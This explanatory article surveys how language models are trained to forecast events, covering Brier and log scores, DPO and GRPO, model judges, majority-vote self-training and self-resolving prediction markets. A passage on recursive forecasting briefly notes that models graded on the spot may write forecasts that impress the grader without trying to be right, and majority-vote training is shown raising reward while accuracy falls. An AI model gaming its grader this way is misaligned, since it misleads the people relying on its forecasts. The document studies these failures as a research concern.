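# Can language models improve their forecasts by judging them?

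## How forecasts are scored, and the four jobs a model judge can do

Judgemental forecasting means assigning probabilities to events that no formula predicts well, such as elections, court rulings and appointments. People have long done this using news, experience and argument, and researchers have recently trained large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to do it too. Forecasters improve by learning how their forecasts turned out, but they have to wait for the outcomes. Developers have therefore asked whether a language model can supply some of the feedback, even on its own forecasts. The answer depends a good deal on what the model judges and what it knows when it judges.

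One question in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) asks whom Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. A language model wrote the question from a live blog in *The Guardian*, along with a line of background (parliament had a vote on its calendar), a resolution rule (parliament's official announcement counts) and the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko. In this pipeline, a different model checks that the article supports the answer and rewrites any wording that gives it away. The forecaster then receives the question and a few news excerpts at least a month older than the resolution date, and returns a name and a probability. Another model compares that name with the answer, and a formula turns the result into a score.

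The forecasting policy is the model that developers are trying to improve. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a policy is a rule for turning a situation into an action. Here, it turns a question and its context into a probability, or an answer with a probability. Resolution means deciding, after the event, how the question came out.

### Scoring a probability

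Suppose the question is a plain yes or no (will parliament confirm Svyrydenko by 17 July?) and the policy puts the chance at 70%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (p − y)²

If parliament confirms her, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

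The main alternative is the log score, y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p), where higher is better and zero is perfect. The 70% forecast scores about −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. The two scores differ most for extreme forecasts. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible 1, but a log score of −4.6, which would keep falling without limit as the forecast approached 100%. Partly for this reason, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, restrict forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the log score can't fall below about −6.9.

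Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true belief, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. For the Brier score the check takes one line. A forecaster who believes the chance is b and states p expects a penalty of

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

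Her forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = b. If she believes 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%. A model trained on a penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome would learn to exaggerate, because with the same 70% belief, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

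Free-text answers need a modified score, because nobody can list every possible prime minister in advance. Chandak and colleagues ask for one name and a probability q that the name is right. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q², so higher is now better. A forecaster who thinks its answer has probability b of being right maximizes its expected score by reporting q = b, which gives an expected score of b². Its best strategy is therefore to name the candidate it thinks most likely and report the probability it actually believes.

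A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins (often ten), compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that occurred, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. A well-calibrated forecast can still be of little use. For example, Gneiting and Raftery describe predicting Seattle's temperature on 4 July from the historical record for that date. Such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely to be much help. The Brier and log scores reflect both calibration and sharpness, which is one reason to train on them rather than on calibration error alone.

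### Three ways to train on a score

A score affects the policy only when some procedure feeds it back. The simplest is fine-tuning on selected outputs. The policy writes many forecasts with their reasoning, the developer discards the weak ones, and further training makes the model more likely to produce text like the ones that were kept. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), kept only outputs whose Brier score beat that of the human crowd. This filter favours bold forecasts that happened to be right, which can leave the model overconfident, so they also dropped forecasts more than 15 percentage points away from the crowd's.

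Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from ranked pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for cases where people prefer one response to another. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and it uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. Write g for the log of how much likelier a response has become under the new model than under the frozen copy. The training loss is then

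−log σ(β·[g(preferred) − g(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The push is strongest on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. No separate reward model is necessary.

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger applied the method to forecasting in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025). They had a model write several lines of reasoning on each resolved question from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, then used the outcomes to rank the lines of reasoning in pairs. Standard DPO uses only the order within a pair, so a small difference between the two counts as much as a large one.

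Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the size of the differences between rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. Earlier methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the policy should do on each problem. GRPO instead has the policy attempt the same problem several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

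The table shows a group of four forecasts on one yes-or-no question, with the negative Brier score as the reward. The last column averages the rewards for the two outcomes, assuming the true chance of a yes is 70%.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average at a true chance of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| 70% | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
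| 50% | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 30% | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.10 |

The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. Turtel and colleagues skip this step when they train forecasters because the spread depends on which forecasts the model happened to sample, so dividing by it interferes with the incentive that a proper scoring rule provides.

All three methods accept scores from any source, and the source doesn't change the arithmetic of training. The score can be an outcome reward, based on what happened in the world, or a judge reward, based on a model's opinion formed without seeing the outcome or a reference answer.

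### Four jobs for a model judge

A judge is a language model that scores or labels an output. It is a self-judge if it is the policy or a frozen copy of the policy, and a same-family judge if it comes from the same developer's series of models as the policy, whatever its size. Whether the judge has later information is at least as important as which model it is. Later information means facts that the judge can see and the forecaster could not, such as a news article published after the event.

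People use "judge" for work that ranges from clerical checking to second-guessing a forecast, and often for writing questions too, because the same models write them.

| Job | What the model sees | Later information | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | A news article or similar source | Yes if the source reports the outcome, otherwise no | The source, or later reporting |
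| Resolving questions | The question and reports from after the event | Yes | The public record |
| Matching answers | The question, the known answer and the forecaster's answer | Yes, in the form of the known answer | The known answer |
| Scoring a forecast or its reasoning early | The question, the forecast and the evidence behind it | None, or only part of the story | Nothing until the event resolves |

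Forecasting questions can be written from news published before or after the outcome. The Ukrainian question was written from an article that already contained the answer, so it was written and resolved at the same time. This approach risks leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the forecaster through the question or its context. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) instead freeze a collection of news at a cutoff date, generate questions from it about what will happen next, and use a separate model to determine the answers.

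That separate model is the resolver. It reads news published after the cutoff and decides whether the event occurred, and the pipeline discards questions that the resolver cannot settle with high confidence. Its mistakes add noise to the training data, but because it never sees a forecast, the policy cannot influence them by writing more persuasively. Turtel and colleagues contrast the resolver with judges that only re-evaluate the information the forecaster already had, and whose rewards can pass on their own biases.

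Answer matching is narrower still. The matcher checks whether two answers mean the same thing, for example whether "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" is the same person as "Geoffrey Hinton", and doesn't have to estimate how likely any outcome was. Chandak and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series, as the matcher when training the larger Qwen3-8B as the policy. The matcher is therefore a same-family judge, but it is given the right answer, so its reward is an outcome reward that a model helps to compute. Sharing a family with the policy matters much less here than it would for a judge that had to rely on its own assessment of a forecast.

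Scoring a forecast before the outcome is known is a different kind of task. A recent case comes from Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, who train a forecaster that searches the web in stages. A judge reads each stage and grades it under five headings: the searches, the handling of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the running notes. It sees the question and the forecaster's visible work up to that point, and the training never uses the outcome. (The judge, GLM-5.2, comes from a different developer than the Qwen policy, so it is neither a self-judge nor a same-family one.)

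In the Ukrainian case, a judge like this could have flagged in June 2025 that a forecast left out an obvious candidate, or that a jump from 30% to 60% rested on a single rumour. It could not have checked whether the forecast named the right person. A judgement that 60% was too high would have been a second forecast made from the same evidence.

A judge can have information from after the forecast date without knowing the outcome. For example, it might grade a forecast from 17 June using newspapers from 10 July, when parliament has yet to vote. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a later prediction like this can serve as a training signal, whereas the model's own prediction at the question date adds nothing new. A judge may also have learned the outcome from training data that run past the event, so withholding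 the article does not guarantee that the judge lacks that knowledge.

### Delay and noise

Outcomes are the real test of a forecast, but one problem with training on them is delay. The questions that Turtel and colleagues use have horizons of 7 to 90 days, and a developer who waited for the longest of them to resolve would get about four rounds of feedback a year. The standard remedy is to train on events that have already resolved but that fall after the end of the model's own training data, and to hide everything published since the forecast date. This removes the wait but limits the supply of questions. Each new model has usually been trained on more recent text, so it can answer from memory questions that an earlier model had to forecast.

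A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% is the best possible, but it still gets the 0.49 penalty the three times in ten that the event doesn't happen. The table of advantages shows how this affects training. The overconfident 90% forecast gets the largest reward when the event happens, and the 30% forecast, the worst of the four, gets it when the event doesn't. The 70% forecast does best only on average, and its lead is much smaller than the variation in reward between outcomes.

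A small difference in skill shows up reliably in average scores only over many questions. Suppose one forecaster says 70% and another says 60%, on events whose true chance is 70%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it does not. The average lead is 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 per question, so it takes roughly 340 independent questions for the expected lead to reach two standard errors. That many are seldom available, because many real events move together and some kinds are rare. Lee and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which happen once every four years and differ each time.

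Yes-or-no questions also make the reward noisy. A coin-flip answer to an even question is right half the time, so poor reasoning is often rewarded, which is part of why Chandak and colleagues prefer questions that ask for a name. Even with those questions, a long piece of work receives only a single number as its reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO gives every token (roughly, every word) in an attempt the same value. If a forecaster searches well, misreads one article and is still right by luck, training therefore makes it more likely to misread the next article too. Chai and colleagues cite the delay and the noise as reasons to grade each stage of the work separately, without waiting for the event.

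## What theory says a judge without the outcome can teach

Suppose a judge reads a forecast of p before the event and puts the chance at q. It can't compute the forecast's Brier score, because nobody knows the outcome yet, but it can compute the score it expects. The formula is the one for a forecaster weighing up her own report, with the judge's probability in place of her belief:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

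Training on this score moves the policy's forecast p towards the judge's forecast q until the two match. If the true chance is t, the policy's expected score against the actual outcome is (p − t)² + t(1 − t). Moving all the way from p to q therefore improves the policy only on questions where q is closer to t than p was.

If a model forecasts 50% for an event whose true chance is 30%, training it toward a judge's estimate of 35% would improve the forecast, and training it toward 60% would make it worse. An estimate of 5% is further from the truth than the model's own forecast, but training toward it at first moves the forecast in the right direction. The forecast improves until it reaches 30%, then gets worse, and below 10% it is less accurate than it was at the start. Without outcomes, a developer can't tell when to stop training.

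Judges are also inconsistent, and the same judge may put an event at 40% on one reading and 60% on the next. Over many readings, the average penalty is the squared distance from p to the judge's average probability, plus a constant, so the policy learns to report that average. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) derive an equivalent result for the log score in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, showing that a forecaster scored against someone else's probability does best by reporting what it expects that probability to be.

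### What a model can learn from its own average

A self-judge can improve the policy's forecasts by averaging out their random variation, even though it has the same weights as the policy and often the same evidence. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers the same question several times will usually give different forecasts. Suppose the true chance is 0.30 and three attempts give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25, which average 0.10. If the judge takes the mean forecast, 0.5, as its own probability and training moves every forecast there, the squared error falls to 0.04.

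The 0.06 that disappears is the variance, the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. The 0.04 that remains is the square of the bias, since the mean is 0.20 too high. Once all the forecasts agree, a judge that reports their mean can't improve them further.

The squared error of an average forecast is never higher than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, uses this result to justify averaging many independent forecasts of each question. A developer can therefore get this benefit without training, by running the model several times and taking the mean. Training the model on the mean would remove the need for the extra runs.

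The gain in accuracy can be modest. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten independent forecasts from GPT-5.1 with Perplexity search, which improved the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.1517 to 0.1417. Averaging ten independent runs should remove nine tenths of the variance, so even an unlimited number would have lowered the score only to about 0.141. Meanwhile, a measure of inconsistency between the forecasts for an event and for its opposite fell by 76%. A developer who tracked only consistency would have greatly overestimated the gain in accuracy.

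A different model can remove more error if it makes different mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that averaging works because forecasters' errors are partly independent and cancel, while the signal they share remains. Models' errors may not be independent enough for averaging to help much. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw or an away win in football matches. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.943, and the mean of all seven beat the average member by only 0.0047, on Brier scores between 0.506 and 0.546. Some of this agreement is justified, since good forecasters should all favour a much stronger team, and the best model roughly matched the bookmakers. But the small gain from averaging shows how little the models could have improved by converging.

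Training on outcomes can add information that averaging cannot. Turtel and colleagues compared scoring rules and used a statistical model to split each trained forecaster's improvement into less bias, less noise and more information, meaning forecasts that more closely track what happens. The forecaster trained on the Brier score had the largest gain from information of the variants they compared, and little of its improvement came from reduced noise.

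### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A simpler scheme uses a majority vote instead of the judge's probability. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each attempt that matches it earns a reward. Researchers use this method to train models on mathematics problems without an answer key.

On forecasting questions, training on the majority answer can do damage even when the majority favours the likelier outcome. Suppose a policy answers only yes or no, and the share of its attempts that say yes, 70%, serves as its forecast. The majority says yes, so training pushes that share towards 100%. If 70% was the right probability, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30 as the share reaches 100%. Expected accuracy rises from 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) to 70%, so a developer who only counted correct answers would see an improvement.

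*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. Training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference policy. If each round uses the current policy as the reference and maximizes this objective exactly, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β set to 1, a share of 70% becomes 86% after one round, then 95%, then 98%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The paper proves that the policy converges to certainty on its initial majority answer, assuming the majority never changes and every round makes some progress. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier proof that majority-vote training drives the model's most likely answer to certainty, whether or not that answer is correct.

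Taking more votes doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the error caused by drawing few samples from the error that remains however many samples the model draws. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. The majority is then correct 35% of the time with three votes and only about 2% of the time with 101. The model generally can't detect this without outside help, because a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a correct one. Wang and colleagues therefore try to reduce only the sampling error, by making training more cautious on questions where the votes are split.

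In mathematics experiments by He and colleagues, a small Qwen model trained with majority-vote rewards at first did as well on competition problems as a model trained on the correct answers. Later its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and even with the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model just became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

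He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, but *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that models that start out confident never collapse, even in much longer training. The disagreement matters less for forecasting, because a forecaster can get worse even if its training looks stable. A model that has found the one correct answer to a mathematics problem loses nothing by becoming certain of it, but a model that becomes certain of an event with a 70% chance has become a worse forecaster.

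Rewards for other kinds of agreement also need some ground truth. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training language models to be consistent across related questions, but recommend combining this with training on ground-truth data or rewards to prevent trivial solutions. One trivial solution for a forecaster is to answer 50% to every yes-or-no question, so that its forecasts for an event and for its opposite always add up to 100%.

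### When checking is easier than producing

The main argument for self-judging is that recognizing a good answer can be easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking that a finished grid obeys the rules. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

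f is the model that produces answers, g is the verifier and J is the average quality of a set of answers. In the simplest version, the verifier's scores decide which answers to keep. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier keeps 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, a gap of 24 percentage points. If the verifier kept correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model could gain from its own judgement, before any retraining.

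A positive gap is a good sign for forecasting only if quality is measured with a proper score. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a related definition, in which the gap is positive if the answer a verifier picks is correct more often than a single attempt, and it treats a majority vote as a verifier. By that definition, the 70% forecaster has a gap of 12 percentage points, because the vote is correct 70% of the time and a single attempt is correct 58% of the time, even though following the vote makes the forecaster's probabilities worse.

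Song and colleagues found that the accuracy models gain by filtering their own answers varies widely between tasks. On mathematics problems, medium and large models generally gained accuracy when they reasoned before judging an answer, while the smallest models gained almost none. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% unaided and gained 17 percentage points by filtering, but the smaller versions gained essentially nothing. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one percentage point at every size, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking its answer adds little.

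Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate that explanation. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and found that the models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it. The two findings may differ partly because Davidson and colleagues mainly gave models a correct and a corrupted statement to assess, while Song and colleagues had models check their own attempts. In both accounts, though, the model needs some exposure to the fact. Davidson and colleagues found that models could neither produce nor recognize facts on which they had too little data. A future outcome is an extreme case, because no text reporting it exists yet. Any advantage a judge has on forecasts therefore has to come from the reasoning and the evidence.

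A judge with the sources can check some of that reasoning step by step, confirming that parliament has scheduled a vote, or that a poll showed a ten-point lead. Unlike a proof, a forecast can pass every such check and still be far off, because the facts don't settle how much weight each of them deserves. A judge working from memory could also accept a forecast that rests on last year's officeholder. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer if asked for it, but accepted both the old and the new one if asked to verify them.

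A judge can correct a forecaster's arithmetic without knowing the outcome. Suppose a bill has to pass three stages, and the forecaster gives it chances of 80%, 70% and 50% (each assuming it passed the stage before) but a 40% chance of passing all three. The judge can multiply the three chances and correct the 40% to 28%. This doesn't correct any errors in the three chances themselves. If the forecaster underestimated the last stage and the true chance of passing all three was 45%, the corrected forecast is further from the truth than the original.

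A judge can also notice evidence that the forecaster overlooked. When the same model plays both roles, this works if the model notices the evidence in some attempts and misses it in others. If two attempts out of five mention that a vote needs a two-thirds majority, a judge that reads all five can apply the point to the other three, and its probability may then be better than the average of the five. In this way, a self-judge can reduce bias as well as variance. Self-judging doesn't help when the model never finds a document or always misreads it.

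Comparing two forecasts is often easier than scoring one, especially when they are far apart. Under the Brier score, a judge should prefer whichever forecast is closer to its own probability. Suppose an event's true chance is 75% and the judge estimates 55%. The judge correctly prefers a forecast of 80% to one of 20%, because it only needs to know that the chance is above 50%. Between 60% and 80%, it would need to know that the chance is above 70%, so it wrongly picks 60%. Comparison can therefore rule out forecasts that are far off, but as the policy improves and its attempts get closer together, the judge needs to be nearly as precise as a good forecaster. Song and colleagues saw a comparable decline when a model ran knockout tournaments between its own answers to mathematics problems. Later rounds generally added less than earlier ones, which they attribute to surviving answers that benefit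 from the verifier's mistakes.

Repeating the cycle also brings diminishing returns. When Song and colleagues trained models on their own filtered answers to mathematics problems and then had them answer and filter again, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. The answers also became less varied, so a large batch of attempts was less likely to contain a correct one. They note that the process adds no new information. The gap was larger when more capable models checked the same model's answers.

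### Predicting one's own next forecast

Waiting is one way to get new information. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Arun describes a proposal called recursive forecasting, most of which he credits to a colleague, Alex. It addresses models that care only about rewards that arrive soon after they answer. If such a model has always had its long-range forecasts graded on the spot, it may write forecasts that impress the grader and make little effort to be right. Recursive forecasting replaces one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. His example is an election on 7 November:

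| Date | What the model predicts | What determines its score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will say in September about its October forecast | Its answer on 7 September |
| 7 September | What it will forecast on 7 October | Its answer on 7 October |
| 7 October | Who will win | The result on 7 November |

Suppose the three answers give a candidate a 40% chance of winning in August, 48% in September and 55% in October, and she wins. If the penalty for each answer is its squared difference from the next one, August's is 0.0064 and September's is 0.0049. Only October's penalty uses the result, which counts as 1, and it is 0.2025.

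The later model judges the earlier one, so the earlier one scores best by reporting the probability it expects the later one to give. If the later model reports its best estimate, that expectation equals today's best estimate of the candidate's chances. A forecaster who gives 40% now but expects to give 50%, on average, next month should move to 50% now. The later model's probability will usually be closer to the truth because it draws on another month of polls and news, whereas a model judging its own forecast rereads the same evidence.

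Arun compares the scheme to temporal difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods that update an estimate using the next estimate, without waiting for the end. The update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s′ is the situation that follows, r is any reward received in between, γ is the discount on later rewards and α is the size of the update. In the election example, V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) the September one. No reward comes from the world in between, so r is 0, and γ is 1 because nothing is discounted. With α at 0.1, the August forecast of 40% would move a tenth of the way to 48%, to 40.8%. The aims differ, though. Temporal difference learning makes a model better at estimating, while recursive forecasting is meant mainly to get a capable model to report what it already thinks.

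The final forecast must be scored against the real result. Otherwise, the model could forecast 90% in August, September and October without penalty. The result constrains the October forecast, which constrains September's, which constrains August's. The scheme also fails if the forecasts influence the event, or if the model doubts that the developer will score it this way.

A consistent bias can build up along the chain. Suppose the model's honest estimate is 0.40, but it adds 0.03 to whatever it expects the next answer to be. In a chain of four reports, the last is 0.43. The model anticipates that when making the report before it, which is therefore 0.46, and so on back to the first, which is 0.52. Arun shows that a constant shift like this could come from maximizing expected Brier reward plus a small bonus proportional to the forecast. Each report then rises by the same amount, so the bias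 grows linearly. Under the log score it grows exponentially (for a small bonus, each report multiplies the odds by roughly the same factor). Errors from lack of skill don't build up like this, because a model that forecasts elections poorly makes that error once, in its forecast of the result.

Arun expects training to correct the bias, because the developer can observe and penalize the error at every step. But the penalties are small. Each shift of 0.03 adds an average of only 0.0009 to the squared error, or 0.0036 for the whole chain, while the first report's error of 0.12 is 0.0144 when squared. The last report is the hardest to correct, because its score depends on a single win or loss. With a true chance of 40%, it would take roughly 4,300 independent elections for the expected advantage of 0.40 over 0.43 to reach two standard errors. Errors at the earlier steps should be easier to detect,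 since forecasts a month apart usually differ by much less than a forecast and a result.

### Markets that resolve themselves

Some questions never get a clear answer, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime. For these cases, economists and computer scientists have developed peer prediction, a family of schemes that reward people for honest answers by comparing their answers with other people's. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen propose one such scheme, a self-resolving prediction market, which can also be used on questions that do resolve.

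Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and add their own probability. After each report the market closes with a fixed probability, and the last report takes the place of the outcome. The last few participants get a flat fee. Everyone else gets a payment for moving the forecast closer to the last report:

payment = r·log(p/p₀) + (1 − r)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the report before the participant's, p is the participant's report, and r is the last report. A participant who moves the forecast from 50% to 60% gains about 0.06 if the last report is 70% and loses about 0.06 if it is 40%.

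Srinivasan and colleagues show that just paying people to agree with one another would not make them honest. If the second person sees the first person's report, the first can gain by exaggerating, because confident agreement scores higher than hesitant agreement. Under this kind of log scoring, two forecasters who both say 95% get −0.20, while two who both say 70% get −0.61. Majority votes have a similar problem, because certainty makes agreement easier there too. If the second person doesn't see the report, the first gains by moving it towards what someone without her private information would think.

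The market avoids both problems by ensuring that the last participant knows much more than the people whose payments depend on her report. If enough well-informed people report after a participant, that participant has little influence on the final forecast, and the last report becomes a reasonable substitute for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that each participant does best by being honest as long as the others are.

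The proof assumes that participants are rational and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. They must share a common prior, meaning that they would all give the same probability if they had the same information. Each must also have an informative private signal, and these signals must be independent given the truth, meaning that once the outcome is known, one participant's signal doesn't help predict another's.

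Suppose each clue points to yes or no and is right 70% of the time. If the last forecaster has at least 45 independent clues that a participant lacks, Srinivasan and colleagues' bound guarantees that the participant's expectation of the last forecaster's belief is within one percentage point of her own belief. The bound is cautious, so fewer clues may be enough.

Copies of one language model fit some of these conditions better than people do. They have the same weights, so it is natural to assume a common prior, but they may not update correctly. Independence is harder to satisfy, because forty-five copies that have read the same article share one clue, and if the article is misleading, it misleads all of them. Sampling the model again changes the wording and the number it gives but adds no new fact about the world. A copy could then predict the last report well just by knowing the model's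 habits, and be rewarded for a shared bias. Giving each copy different documents would help, but the copies would still share whatever errors they learned in training.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) settles a market using submitted evidence rather than treating the last belief as the truth. Participants can submit evidence as well as probabilities, and once the market has collected a set number of items, it picks an outcome at random, with better odds for outcomes that more of the evidence supports. A language model checks the submissions, and participants can put up a stake to challenge its decisions. The main example is a market on which language model is better at some task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Collecting enough good test questions can settle that market, but evidence gathered in June about a vote in July can't stand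 in for the result, though it can improve a forecast.

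## Training on a model's own attempts, scored by what happened

Several research teams have described language models that teach themselves to forecast. In most of their experiments so far, the model writes many lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability, and training favours those whose probabilities came closest to the outcome. This method requires events with known outcomes, but nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

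*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* describes an early version of this training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 wrote 73,632 forecasts with reasoning on questions that had already resolved, and 13,253 passed a filter that required them to beat the human crowd's Brier score. The researchers then fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent of these. Adding this model to their forecasting system improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. The paper calls the method self-supervised, which is true only in that models wrote the text, since the filter relied on the questions' outcomes and the crowd's forecasts.

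### Ranked pairs and a control with random rankings

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* removed the human crowd from the procedure. The researchers used 9,800 yes-or-no Polymarket questions that resolved between 1 July and 15 December 2024 for training, and another 2,300 that resolved between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025 for testing. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and a Qwen model that had already been trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

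For each training question, the model read news summaries from two weeks before the question resolved, then wrote its reasoning and a probability. It then tried again, up to four times, until it gave a different probability. The researchers dropped questions on which it never changed its answer, which left 9,427 pairs. In each pair, they ranked the forecast closer to the outcome higher. If the event didn't happen, for example, a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8%. They then trained each model on its pairs with direct preference optimization.

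This training could improve a model even if it learned nothing from the outcomes, because the model also practises writing forecasts and sees thousands of news summaries from the months just before the test. The researchers therefore trained another copy of each model on the same pairs, but picked the winners at random. Their training differs only in whether the rankings reflect what happened, so the gap between the two copies' scores measures how much the model learned from the outcomes.

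| Brier score on the test questions | Before training | Random rankings | Rankings by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The paper reports these scores as improvements of 7–10% over the untrained models, which bring both models level with GPT-4o's 0.196. Random rankings account for a third of Phi-4's gain. The researchers suggest that Phi-4 learned from the news itself, because its original training data ended much earlier than DeepSeek-R1 14B's. Random rankings made no difference for DeepSeek-R1 14B, so its whole gain came from the outcomes. The difference between the two kinds of ranking was statistically significant for both models.

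The control doesn't show what the model learned from the outcomes. It may have learned to make more extreme forecasts. If forecasts of 70% and 90% are paired on an event whose true chance is 70%, the 90% forecast is closer to the outcome, and so wins, seven times in ten, although it is the worse forecast. The results fit this pattern. The share of DeepSeek-R1 14B's forecasts that came within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 23% to 33%, while the share that missed by more than about 71 points rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. On these questions, the gain in close forecasts outweighed the extra large misses. The model could also have learned from the outcomes how often Polymarket questions resolve as yes, which doesn't require reasoning better about any particular event.

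### Reinforcement learning on resolved events

Later studies used reinforcement learning, which takes into account the size of an error as well as its rank. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained the same DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and then on a larger set that added 100,000 questions generated from news. They trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions made the model memorize the outcomes. Their most accurate model was trained with ReMax, a relative of GRPO that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average.

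In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B using the frozen news collection and separate resolver described earlier. Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, ran a similar experiment on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, using the training service of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. It reported the experiment in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 post on the lab's website.

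In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence. The model also forecast each event as of several dates, seeing only the news available by each date, so each outcome could be used to score about four forecasts. Training on several dates per event gave a better score than training on one, which suggests a way to get more feedback from a limited number of outcomes.

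| Study | Model and training questions | Reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | DeepSeek-R1 14B; 110,000 | Brier | 1,265 Polymarket questions, forecast after every training question had resolved | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B; 5,120 | Log | 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, forecast from February 2025 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
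| Mantic | gpt-oss-120b; about 10,000 | Brier | A Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | 38.6 points | 45.8 points |
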